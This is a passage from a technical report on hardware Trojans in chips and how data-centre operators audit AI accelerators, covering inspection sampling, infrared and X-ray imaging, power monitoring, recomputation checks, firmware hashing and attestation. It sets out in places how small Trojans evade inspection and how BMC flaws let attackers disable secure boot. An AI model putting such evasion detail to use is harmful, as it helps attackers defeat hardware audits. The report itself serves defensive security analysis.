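If 1% of the chips are altered, 299 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the foundry has altered the masks, every chip made with them contains the Trojan, so f is 1 and a single inspection is enough.

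If all the chips are the same, the auditor can also divide the work. Thirty laboratories could each photograph a different thirtieth of the die, each on a different chip. Each laboratory would then need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, instead of 30,000 hours. Dividing the work is much less reliable when only some chips are altered, because a laboratory that received an altered chip might photograph a clean part of it. Inspecting 299 whole dies at the same speed would take about 9 million hours of microscope time.

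Sampling works badly against an attacker who alters only a few chips. Suppose that a data centre has M chips, of which m are altered, and that the auditor inspects k. As long as m is small, the probability of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − k/M)^m

If three of 100,000 chips are altered, inspecting 299 gives the auditor less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to destroy about 63,000 chips.

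All these figures assume perfect inspection. If an inspector finds the Trojan in only half of the altered chips, f in the formula becomes f/2, and the auditor needs 598 chips instead of 299. This calculation still assumes that the misses are independent. If the microscope cannot show a particular kind of change, inspecting more chips with it will not reveal that change.

The chosen chips also have to represent the rest. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls a survey of memory cards that were all labelled as the same product from the same brand but had very different chips inside. An auditor who samples by label could miss a whole group of chips from another source. Huang also points out that most methods check either a similar chip or one that then passes through strangers' hands on its way back to the owner. Either way, the owner can't be certain what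 is in their own device.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

Infrared inspection can check the actual device a user has. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect some of this light. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest layer of metal. The chip can stay on its circuit board and still works afterwards.

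The method works only with packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, as several common types do, including the flip-chip packages used for many large processors. Resolution is the bigger limitation. Huang's sharpest picture has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, close to the limit for this light, while a typical logic cell in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. Single cells therefore blur into their neighbours, but memory blocks and other large structures are easy to count.

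In 2026 Huang applied this to the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip whose source code is partly public. Huang reports in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), on the blog bunniestudios, that sharper infrared pictures from a commercial laser microscope show the same number of memory blocks as the code. A chip this size could hold several kilobytes of hidden memory if nobody inspected it, but Huang estimates that at most a few dozen bytes could escape this inspection. Huang suggests checking anything suspicious with an electron microscope.

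Huang proposes combining infrared inspection with a chip's self-tests. A Trojan might fake the correct answers to a test, but only with extra circuitry. The more of the chip's internal state the answers include, the more circuitry the Trojan needs, until the addition is big enough to show up in the infrared image. Huang supports this with a rough calculation rather than an experiment.

By the same reasoning, the ERM layout might be just large enough to detect, though nobody has tried. Its 14 square micrometres would cover about 11 of Huang's smallest pixels. An inspector would still need a picture of a clean chip for comparison, and could easily overlook 11 slightly altered pixels among many millions.

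X-rays give much sharper pictures. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) describes three-dimensional pictures of a chip's interior at 4-nanometre resolution. In ptychography, the sample moves through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, and a computer works out the sample's structure from how it scatters the rays. Slight wobbling of the beam had blurred earlier pictures, so the researchers took many short exposures and used them to correct for the movement.

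However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, and the researchers had cut it out of the chip, so the method destroyed the chip despite being described as non-destructive. An 800-square-millimetre die has about 40 million times the area of such a sample. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), though an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. An earlier version of the technique did not require cutting out a sample and imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

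Both experiments used the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator the size of a building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine at NIST that fits in a laboratory. It imaged part of a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres in just over ten hours. The previous detector had taken about 240 hours to image the same region, and the researchers calculate that the new one could have produced a comparable picture in less than two.

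That region had a volume of about 1,200 cubic micrometres and covered roughly 360 square micrometres of the chip's surface. Even at two hours per region, imaging an 800-square-millimetre die would take more than 4 million hours. The researchers had also ground the chip down to six layers of circuitry. They write that the semiconductor industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nanometres. For now, destructive microscopy remains the practical way to look for a trigger the size of one or two cells.

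### Differences that may not show

Some changes to a chip do not alter its visible shapes. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. Huang notes that most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy, would not reveal a Trojan that consists only of altered doping. Special electron-microscope techniques can show differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using them across a whole die to be costly and difficult. DiBattista and colleagues use one such technique on their 10 nm chips to locate the main doped regions before removing the wiring. They do not test whether it would reveal a small malicious change within one of those regions.

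Small changes to analog circuits are also hard to detect. The comparison by Puschner and colleagues covered only standard-cell areas, where every cell has many identical copies. An analog circuit may be the only one of its kind on the chip, so an inspector has to measure its parts against the layout and decide whether a slight difference in size is deliberate or due to process variation. The SenTrojan study's second kind of Trojan, which adjusts a sensor's existing parts instead of adding new ones, would pose this problem if someone built it into a chip. An added analog trigger such as A2's should be easier to find, because it puts new parts where the layout has none.

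The method depends on a trustworthy layout, which Puschner and colleagues assume they have. The inspector also has to find someone willing to release the layout.

The inspector may not need the full design, though. The layout files in the public dataset contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type, with no wiring or indication of what the cell does. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells using these reduced files. A chip designer could perhaps let an outside laboratory check the cells without revealing how the chip works.

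### Making a layout harder to alter

Designers can make inspection easier before they send a chip to the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving out cells that look too much alike. A foundry could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell that the layout calls for, so the comparison would reveal it. In a 28 nm test design, leaving these cells out added 0.013% to the area, 0.022% to the power use and 0.047% to the timing. They also ask the companies that design cell libraries to give every type of cell a different pattern of vias, so that chip designers would not have to avoid any.

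Another approach is to leave an attacker as little opportunity as possible to add anything. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues organised a contest to test this, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025). Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to protect a set of layouts for a 7 nm process, and three experts tried to insert Trojans into the results. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. The protected layouts had to meet the usual requirements for speed and manufacturability, so the defenders could not sacrifice either for security.

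Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The rules helped the attackers because the organisers told them which parts of each design held sensitive data, which a real attacker might have to work out. The rules also helped the defenders, who received the altered layouts back and could examine them directly. A real customer receives only chips and has to recover the structure with a microscope, which Knechtel and colleagues say is becoming harder in advanced processes.

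The contest covered only added logic, not changes to doping, and it did not require the Trojans to be well hidden. It therefore shows that careful layout does not reliably keep additions out, but it does not show how many an inspector would miss. The researchers note that commercial design tools currently have no functions for protecting a layout in this way.

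## Which findings carry over to AI accelerators and server racks

None of the Trojans described so far was in a data-centre AI accelerator. The Michigan team put A2 into a small processor, the Irvine group attacked a solar inverter, and the four chips that Puschner and colleagues photographed measured about one to two square millimetres. An accelerator can be hundreds of times larger, and it works in sync with thousands of others. Some of these differences make a Trojan harder to find, but others would make it easier.

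### Trojans in AI accelerators

Researchers have studied Trojans in accelerators mostly in simulation and on FPGAs, and these Trojans usually cause wrong answers. In *FINN-Tro*, for example, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) used a Trojan to make simple image classifiers mislabel images on a small FPGA board that drew about 2 watts.

GPUs in a large training cluster draw far more power than the small board. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 1,200 watts. A Trojan that drew one milliwatt would account for one part in 2,000 of the small board's power, but only one part in 1.2 million of the GPU's maximum. FPGA experiments can also avoid process variation by testing the clean and infected circuits on the same chip, which is impossible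 with a GPU.

NVDLA, whose code Nvidia has published, is the best-known open accelerator design and a step closer to a real product. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models can help engineers check a design before manufacture, and tries the process on one NVDLA module. The automated workflow identified what needed protecting, described a threat, wrote 31 test requests and ran them in simulation. In 30 cases, the module passed the request on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address that the test did not monitor.

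This is an ordinary weakness, not a Trojan, and it may be harmless in a finished chip if another part blocks such requests first, so the researchers limit their claim to the module. The case study gives no detection rate because nobody had planted a Trojan in the design. The survey also lists reliable ground truth, meaning designs whose flaws are already known, among the field's unsolved problems.

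Work on detecting Trojans from power measurements has begun to include accelerators. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites a paper by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi that applies machine learning to this problem. But encryption circuits are still a popular test case. In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe used 40,000 power recordings from encryption circuits on an FPGA, half of them taken with a Trojan present. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild recordings, on the clean ones only. It rebuilt the Trojan recordings much less accurately, so a large error serves as a warning.

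An encryption circuit repeats the same short calculation, so its normal power use is fairly easy to learn. A GPU's power use varies with the model it is running, the stage of the job and the temperature. To train the same kind of detector for a GPU, somebody would need to record power use under all these conditions on a golden reference, which a buyer rarely has.

In *iThermTroj*, Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues (2025) simulated a Trojan that occasionally falsifies temperature readings in a six-core mobile processor. An earlier detection method missed about 52% of attacks, so they trained small machine-learning classifiers to recognise false readings.

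| Share of readings falsified | Attacks missed by the classifiers | Size of error above which they missed none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 23% | 1 °C |
| 60% | 35% | 1.2 °C |
| 40% | 38% | 2 °C |

Elahi and colleagues put the limit for complete detection at 0.8 °C in their abstract, but in their results it is between 1 and 2 °C. The miss rates also mean little without the false alarm rates, because when 80% of the readings are false, software that flags every reading will miss none of the false ones.

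The larger problem for AI hardware is that the classifiers were trained on a simulated chip's temperatures after they had stabilised, whereas the temperatures of chips in a training cluster may not stabilise for weeks.

### Fast changes are routine in AI training

Achamyeleh and colleagues assume, without measurements, that natural changes in the environment would rarely set off their trigger, Environmental Rate Manipulation (ERM). For AI clusters, several companies have published power measurements, and Google has published some temperature measurements.

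Training a large model consists of many repeated steps. In each step, the GPUs calculate separately at close to full power, then stop to exchange results, which takes little power. They all have to wait for each other, so the power use of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows GPU power falling from near maximum to near idle. In its recording from a large training job, most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so a full cycle took between a third of a second and five seconds.

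Other reports describe similar swings. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of ways to smooth them, describes large clusters whose load drops by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. These drops happen every few seconds at the end of a training step, and less predictably when the software saves its progress, restarts or hits a fault. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports swings of tens of megawatts in Google's clusters, which can repeat every few seconds for weeks or months.

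Google also measured the hottest point on one of its AI chips, where the temperature swung by about 20 °C. Gan and Ranganathan note that the maximum temperature was well under control. Anyone who checked only for overheating would therefore miss the rapid temperature changes.

They do not give the rate of change, but the earlier formula for a regular swing gives a rough idea. A swing of 20 °C from bottom to top has an amplitude A of 10 °C. If it repeats every five seconds, f is 0.2 hertz and the greatest rate of change is

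2πfA = 2π × 0.2 × 10 ≈ 12.6 °C per second

which is about 126 times ERM's limit of 0.1 °C per second. Even if each cycle lasted a minute, the rate would be about 1 °C per second.

This does not prove that ERM would fire in an AI server. The hottest point on a chip changes temperature much faster than the circuit board around it, because metal and coolant absorb heat and smooth out the changes. ERM also needs about five seconds to build up, which is longer than the rising half of a short cycle. Nobody has published how fast the temperature changes at sensors elsewhere in an AI rack. But the assumption that fast changes are rare is wrong for the chip, and an auditor should not accept it for the rest of the rack without measurements.

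How quickly electrical power changes also depends on where it is measured. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how data centres behave as loads on the grid, a GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply spreads the change out. For the whole building, the fastest change takes about 50 milliseconds.

Another assumption is that an attacker can influence the sensor from outside. Solar inverters are often outdoors or on the wall of a house. Servers are in metal racks inside guarded buildings, which would make it harder for outsiders to get close, but not for technicians and other insiders.

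The benchmark programs used in A2 are weak evidence of which signals rarely switch in a GPU, because AI training repeats a limited set of operations a very large number of times. A company that uses a cluster only to train its own models can also control who runs programs on it more strictly than a cloud provider that rents GPUs to anyone.

### Accidental activation and false alarms

Frequent changes give a rate trigger more chances to fire by accident. Suppose that every GPU in a cluster contains the same Trojan and that each normal swing has a one-in-a-billion chance of firing it. With a swing every five seconds, each GPU goes through 17,280 swings a day, and 83,000 GPUs go through about 1.4 billion. The Trojan would then fire by accident 1.4 times a day on average. In a product that rarely sees fast changes, the same trigger could go years without firing.

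The chance of discovering a Trojan depends on its payload. A Trojan that destroys a GPU leaves physical evidence, and a series of similar failures would give the operator a reason to send the broken chips to a laboratory. A single failure might not, because large clusters lose GPUs for ordinary reasons and the training software keeps running without them. A payload that briefly leaked data or changed one number could activate many times without anyone noticing.

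The same swings make it harder to recognise an anomaly. In the clearest example, instruments at the US utility Dominion recorded a pattern that repeated every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz). This was the normal rhythm of AI work, but engineers first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

Even a very good alarm would go off too often at this scale. The fingerprinting example's limit of three standard deviations flags 27 in every 10,000 normal readings. A monitor that applied this limit to each of the cluster's 1.4 billion daily swings would raise almost 4 million false alarms a day. Reducing that to about one a day would require a limit of a little over six standard deviations, and the monitor would then miss many more real anomalies. These figures assume that the swings follow a normal distribution, which is unlikely because of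 restarts and faults.

An operator could instead compare the GPUs with each other, since they all do similar work, but healthy GPUs also differ. *Lit Silicon* (2025) reports that when language models were trained on two servers with AMD MI300X GPUs, some GPUs ran hotter and slower than their neighbours and delayed them. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) traces such differences to airflow and power delivery, which cause some GPUs to slow their clocks. A GPU's position in the server may therefore explain an odd reading, so the comparison has to account for it.

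The power data that operators already collect is too coarse to reveal a small Trojan. In Meta's cluster, the rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings were consistently higher than those from an oscilloscope, which is more accurate but impractical to attach to every rack. If a reading has a random error of 100 watts and the Trojan draws 0.5 microwatts, the higher of the two estimates for A2, then by the earlier formula an operator would need 3.6 × 10¹⁷ readings to detect it. Collecting them at one reading a second would take 11 billion years. Rack data cannot show a dormant trigger, though it might show a payload that shuts down or overloads equipment.

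Operators have started to smooth the swings for reasons unrelated to Trojans, because large, regular swings can wear out equipment and disturb the grid. Google's software spreads a chip's work more evenly over time. In a test, this cut power swings by nearly half and temperature swings from about 20 °C to about 10 °C, and affected performance by less than 1%. Meta's software makes idle GPUs run meaningless calculations, which draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. This removed the swings caused by training and slowed the real work by less than 3%.

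Smoothing should make anomalies easier to detect because there is less normal variation. But it also reduces accidental activations that might expose a Trojan. The balance between these effects will differ between clusters and may change when the operator updates the software.

### Power and cooling equipment

The Irvine group attacked a device that converts electrical power. The closest counterpart in a data centre is the power and cooling equipment, especially the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which provides battery power when the grid fails. Like a solar installation, a UPS contains an inverter.

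AI workloads put unusual stress on this equipment. Gan and Ranganathan warn that large power swings can switch a UPS on unintentionally and often, which shortens its life. UPS units can also malfunction without tampering. Dominion detected an oscillation of nearly 15 hertz that lasted about two hours and came from an area with many data centres. The owner of one facility confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units had caused it. Grid monitoring can therefore help engineers find faulty power equipment, but only once the fault has begun.

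The certification that CSA Group (2026), a certification body, describes for batteries and energy storage covers safety, reliability and fire, and does not involve a search for hidden circuitry. CSA Group also warns that using certified components does not make the whole system certified, because connecting a UPS to switchgear, power distribution and building controls introduces new risks.

The best evidence of security testing comes from the energy sector. In the Department of Energy's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* programme, six US national laboratories examine equipment used to generate and deliver electricity. The department describes a standard process in which testers look for vulnerabilities and list the hardware, software and firmware subcomponents. They choose what to test partly by how common a product is and how much harm its failure would do.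 A parts list should reveal an extra component of the kind found in the Ledger wallets, but it would not reveal a Trojan inside a correctly labelled chip in the right place.

Public reports about hidden parts in energy equipment remain vague. According to pv magazine, a Reuters source described undocumented communication devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers, in addition to the solar inverters that US laboratories later inspected. Investigators in Denmark also looked into unexplained components in imported equipment. The trade group Green Power Denmark said the case did not concern solar equipment and had no link to the American reports.

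Ordinary security flaws in this equipment are much better documented. TechRadar reported that the security company Claroty had found severe vulnerabilities in the network cards of Vertiv UPS units and in climate-control equipment. According to Claroty's research, almost 90% of the building-management systems in data centres use protocols without encryption or authentication (Antipov, 2026, *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров*). An attacker who can send commands to the cooling system over a network has little need for a Trojan. Fixing these flaws is cheaper than inspecting chips and probably removes more risk.

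Governments have begun to act on where grid equipment comes from. Chinese manufacturers make 70% to 90% of essential grid components, including inverters and batteries, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). The White House order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) responds to what it calls foreign exploitation of vulnerabilities in the grid. The text in the Federal Register (2026) lists data centres and AI among the reasons an attack would now do more damage. The energy secretary may order owners to isolate or remove equipment they have already installed.

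It is unclear how far this reaches into data centres. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists the treatment of uninterruptible power supplies among the open questions. A rule about origin also provides weak assurance. It may remove a supplier that a government distrusts, but it gives no evidence about whether any particular device contains a Trojan.

### Checking the answers instead of the chip

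AI accelerators have one advantage over power equipment: somebody can check their work by repeating a calculation elsewhere. If a payload changed the original result, the repeat may reveal the error, whatever set off the trigger.

Hasan, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors*, developed a version of this for a buyer who has only one kind of processor and no golden reference. Their software rewrites each part of a program in several ways that should all give the same result:

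1. The processor runs two versions, one after the other, and compares the results.
2. If the results agree, the program continues.
3. If they differ, the processor runs a third version and accepts the result that two of the three share.

The versions use different instructions in a different order, so the signals inside the processor switch differently. A rare trigger that fires during one version is unlikely to fire in the same way during another. The researchers tested this with several Trojans in OpenRISC, an open processor design, and detected most of those that caused a temporary error. The protected code always runs twice, which roughly doubles its running time.

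Repeating all the work of training a large model would double the cost, which would be hard to justify, but an auditor can repeat a random sample of it on trustworthy hardware. The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting a random sample of chips. Repeating 1% of the work gives a 95% chance of catching a Trojan that corrupts 299 separate pieces of it, but only a 1% chance of catching one that corrupts a single piece. Repeating 1% of the work of Meta's cluster would take about 830 similar GPUs. The auditor should choose the sample only after the cluster has delivered its results, so that nobody can tell in advance which work will be checked.

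In training, the natural unit to check is the stretch between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The auditor loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The operator has to keep the checkpoints and data and be willing to hand them over.

Repeating a calculation on a second, identical chip may catch rate triggers better than value triggers. If a particular number sets off the Trojan, the second chip will receive the same number and probably give the same wrong answer. A rate trigger depends on how fast something changes, and a second chip doing the work at another time is unlikely to go through the same history, so the two results would probably differ. This is inferred rather than tested, because Hasan, Cruz and colleagues excluded triggers that depend on temperature or voltage.

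### Different suppliers, different roundings

Comparing two chips can miss a value trigger if both contain it. The obvious remedy is to repeat the work on a chip from another supplier. Hasan, Cruz and colleagues describe an earlier system, SAFER PATH, that runs the same program on processors from several vendors, but connecting them requires hardware changes.

Different suppliers may not be independent, because they may use the same foundry, buy the same design block or fit the same memory. If the Trojan came from that shared source, both suppliers' chips could contain it. An auditor therefore needs to know where the parts of each chip came from, as well as which company sold it.

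A practical difficulty is that two chips without Trojans may give different results for the same calculation. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it gets 1000.4, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1000.8 rounds to 1001.

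AI accelerators add up thousands of numbers at a time, and different chip models group the additions differently, so their results can differ slightly. The auditor therefore has to accept results within some tolerance of each other, and any malicious change smaller than the tolerance will pass. As with power fingerprints, a tighter tolerance means more false alarms. Small differences can also grow during training, because each step starts from the previous step's result. Comparing short stretches of training from a shared checkpoint limits this growth.

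Two identical chips running identical software should often produce results that match in every digit if the software fixes the order of the operations, so the tolerance can be zero. But identical chips are also the most likely to contain the same Trojan. An auditor could compare identical chips exactly to catch intermittent errors, and compare chips from different suppliers more loosely to catch large errors that every chip of one model shares.

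### Tests for silent data corruption

A chip with a manufacturing defect or worn-out transistors sometimes miscalculates without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Operators of large clusters already test for this by running calculations with known answers on every machine, either before it enters service or between jobs.

These are functional tests, so they will miss a Trojan that stays dormant while they run. Their advantages over factory tests are that they continue for as long as the chip is in use and take place in the real rack, with its temperatures and power swings. Running them while the neighbouring GPUs are busy comes closer to checking behaviour during fast changes than testing in a quiet laboratory does.

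Hasan, Cruz and colleagues interpret a mismatch between two versions of a program as either a Trojan or an ordinary fault, so a mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause. Comparing chips across the cluster may help, because a defect usually affects one chip, while a Trojan in the foundry's masks is present in every chip made from them. If many chips of the same model make the same error on the same input, the cause is more likely to be in the design or the masks, though an accidental design error would look the same. Operators who discard faulty chips without investigating them would lose this evidence.

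### A small chip that checks a large one

Recomputation needs trusted hardware about as powerful as the hardware under test. A verifiable ASIC avoids this requirement. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of job.) An untrusted chip does the calculation and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct, and a slower chip from a source the owner trusts checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if checking the proof takes much less work than doing the calculation.

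For the multiplication of matrices, which makes up most of the work in AI, there is a simple check that needs no proof at all. It is named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose that the untrusted chip multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C. The trusted chip picks a random column r of n zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. If C is wrong, at least one entry in the matrix AB − C is not zero. Changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so they cannot be equal in both cases. At least half of all possible columns therefore reveal the error. The probability that twenty independent checks all miss it is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

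Multiplying the matrices in the usual way takes about 2n³ operations, and one check takes about 6n². If n is 10,000, the multiplication takes 2 trillion operations and twenty checks take 12 billion, about 1/167 as many. The trusted chip could therefore be much slower than the accelerator. It could also be small and use an older manufacturing process, which would make it far easier to inspect under a microscope.

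The guarantee depends on exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, even a correctly computed C will not satisfy the equation exactly, so the checker needs a tolerance again. The trusted chip also has to receive all three matrices, and moving that much data may take longer than the arithmetic. For an accelerator's other operations, the untrusted chip would have to produce a proof, which generally takes far more work than the operation itself.

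Within these limits, the check catches a wrong product the first time the Trojan fires, whether a rare number, a count or a fast change triggered it. But it can't detect a payload that leaves the answer unchanged, such as one that leaks a model's parameters or an encryption key. If a payload shuts the chip down, there is no answer to check, and the harm is done by the time the operator notices. Hasan, Cruz and colleagues exclude shutdown from their method for this reason, and list constant leaks and battery drain as effects that neither their method nor functional testing covers. Anyone worried about leaks has to examine what leaves the chip and the building.

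## What data-centre hardware audits check today

Data-centre operators mostly audit parts, circuit boards and firmware (the built-in software that starts up a device and controls it). They begin these checks when a server is delivered and continue them once it is in daily use. Each check compares something about the server with a reference, so the auditor also has to trust whoever supplied the reference.

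| Check | What the auditor examines | Who vouches for the reference | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and provenance | Part numbers, serial numbers, shipping records | The manufacturer and each seller | Nobody swapped a listed part |
| Visual or X-ray check | The parts and wiring on a board | The company that designed the board | The board matches its design, and nobody added a part later |
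| Firmware comparison | The contents of each firmware file | The company that published the firmware | Nobody changed the firmware |
| Secure boot | The digital signature on each piece of firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | The device started with approved firmware |
| Attestation | A signed report from the chip | The chip's maker | The chip is genuine and started with the expected firmware |
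| Continuous monitoring | Firmware, logs, temperature, power, network traffic | The operator, from earlier records | Nothing visible has changed since installation |

These checks mainly address the third audit question, whether anyone changed the device later. None of them searches a chip's design for hidden logic or compares the finished chip with its layout. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) refers to "the silicon nobody is auditing". That description is about right for the circuits inside the chips, but unfair to operators who check their firmware carefully.

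### Parts lists and circuit boards

An audit starts with a list of what arrived. A single server holds dozens of components and thousands of program files, according to Eclypsium, a company that sells tools for checking them. The auditor compares part and serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and traces who handled the server on its way to the data centre. Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) recommends checking that GPUs are authentic when they arrive and whenever they pass from one customer to another. Osborne says counterfeit chips are entering distribution channels, and these checks can catch some of them, for example when two devices have the same serial number.

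However, a parts list depends on labels, and inventory software usually relies on the identity that each component reports. Shipping records can also be misleading. Some of the Ledger wallets with implants came from an authorised reseller, so a buyer who checked only the seller's credentials would have accepted them.

To find an added part like Ledger's, somebody has to look inside the device. An inspector can photograph a server's circuit board and compare the picture with the design files or with a trusted board. X-rays also show parts hidden beneath other parts or between the layers of the board. A beam of intensity I₀ that passes through a thickness x of some material comes out with intensity

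I = I₀e^(−μx)

where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. It is much higher for copper and solder than for plastic or silicon, so wires and solder joints stand out clearly.

The circuits inside a chip are too small for this kind of inspection to show. If each pixel of the X-ray image covers a square 10 micrometres wide, the layout of the temperature trigger ERM would fill about a seventh of one pixel. Only the much higher-resolution methods described earlier could show it.

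Board inspection leaves the hardware intact, so an operator could inspect every board instead of a sample. If each of the 83,000 GPUs in Meta's cluster had its own board and each inspection took five minutes, the work would take about 6,900 hours. The inspector would also find many innocent differences, because manufacturers substitute equivalent parts when supplies run short. Only the server's maker can say which substitutions it approved.

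### Firmware comparison and secure boot

An auditor checks firmware by calculating its hash, a fixed-length number that depends on every bit of the file, and comparing it with the hash that the publisher lists for the known-good version. With a 256-bit hash, a randomly altered file has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of having the same hash as the original.

A match means that the file is the one the publisher released, but that file may still have faults. Cybersecurity News reports that version 1.6.0 of one firmware package for Nvidia's servers could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up. An unaltered copy of that version would still match its reference. If a publisher hid a malicious function in its firmware, that firmware would also match the published hash.

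Secure boot automatically runs a similar check each time a device starts. The chip's maker builds in a public key, or a hash of one, that nobody can change later. The chip uses the key to check the digital signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system loads. If a signature is wrong, the device stops booting.

A device with secure boot will accept any firmware with a valid signature, including an old version with known flaws, unless it also rejects outdated versions. Secure boot and firmware comparison both examine code, so neither checks for a Trojan made of transistors, which has no file to hash and needs no signature.

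### The small computers that manage servers

Secure boot also works only while it is enabled, and a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) may be able to disable it. The BMC is a small computer on the same board that lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when the server is off. It can install firmware, change start-up settings and restart the server.

Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware that is common in data centres. Nvidia's security researchers wrote nine working exploits to confirm that an attacker could use the flaws. They gained control of a server through its BMC and confirmed that they could switch off secure boot. The firmware also lacked several of modern systems' standard protections against memory errors.

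The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), and many companies besides Nvidia use it. AMI fixed the flaws after Nvidia's researchers sent it detailed reports. Nvidia recommends that operators:

- keep BMCs on a separate network that nobody can reach from the internet
- install firmware updates promptly
- log BMC activity and watch for unexpected changes
- ask suppliers how they build, test and maintain the firmware
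- require the missing memory protections in future products.

Attackers already exploit flaws of this kind. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a vulnerability that Eclypsium had discovered in AMI's BMC software to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity News. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

These flaws affect any search for a hardware Trojan, although none of them was one. A BMC collects the temperature, power and fan readings that an auditor would use to look for unusually fast changes. If someone has compromised the BMC, those readings may be false. An auditor should therefore take at least some measurements with separate instruments.

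### How attestation works

Secure boot happens inside the device, so an outsider cannot see whether it worked. With attestation, the device sends out a signed statement about its identity and its firmware. The details vary between products, but the usual procedure has six steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
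2. When the device starts, it hashes each piece of firmware before running it.
3. A verifier, which is a program on another computer, sends the device a random number.
4. The device signs its measurements together with that number and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
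6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values, called a reference manifest. If they match, it accepts the device.

A device can combine all its firmware hashes into one measurement. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the pieces of firmware in the order they load, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

starting from m₀ = 0. The final m changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders a piece, because each result depends on all the earlier ones.

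Nvidia offers a remote service that checks a GPU's report together with measurements from the server's main processor. The processor's measurements matter because Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs depends on a similar mode in an Intel or AMD processor, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. An operator who relies on the result is therefore trusting chips from at least two companies.

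Attestation is useful even if nobody suspects a Trojan. A model's owner can keep the model encrypted and, as Nvidia recommends, release the decryption key only after the hardware passes attestation. A counterfeit GPU without a valid private key would fail, as would a genuine GPU that accurately reported altered firmware.

In a survey by the market-research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*. The consortium is an industry group that promotes confidential computing, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

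### Why attestation cannot clear the silicon

Suppose two GPUs have valid keys and run identical firmware, but one has a dormant Trojan in its circuits. The procedure measures the firmware and does not examine the circuits, so both GPUs produce the same measurement and a valid signature, and the verifier accepts both.

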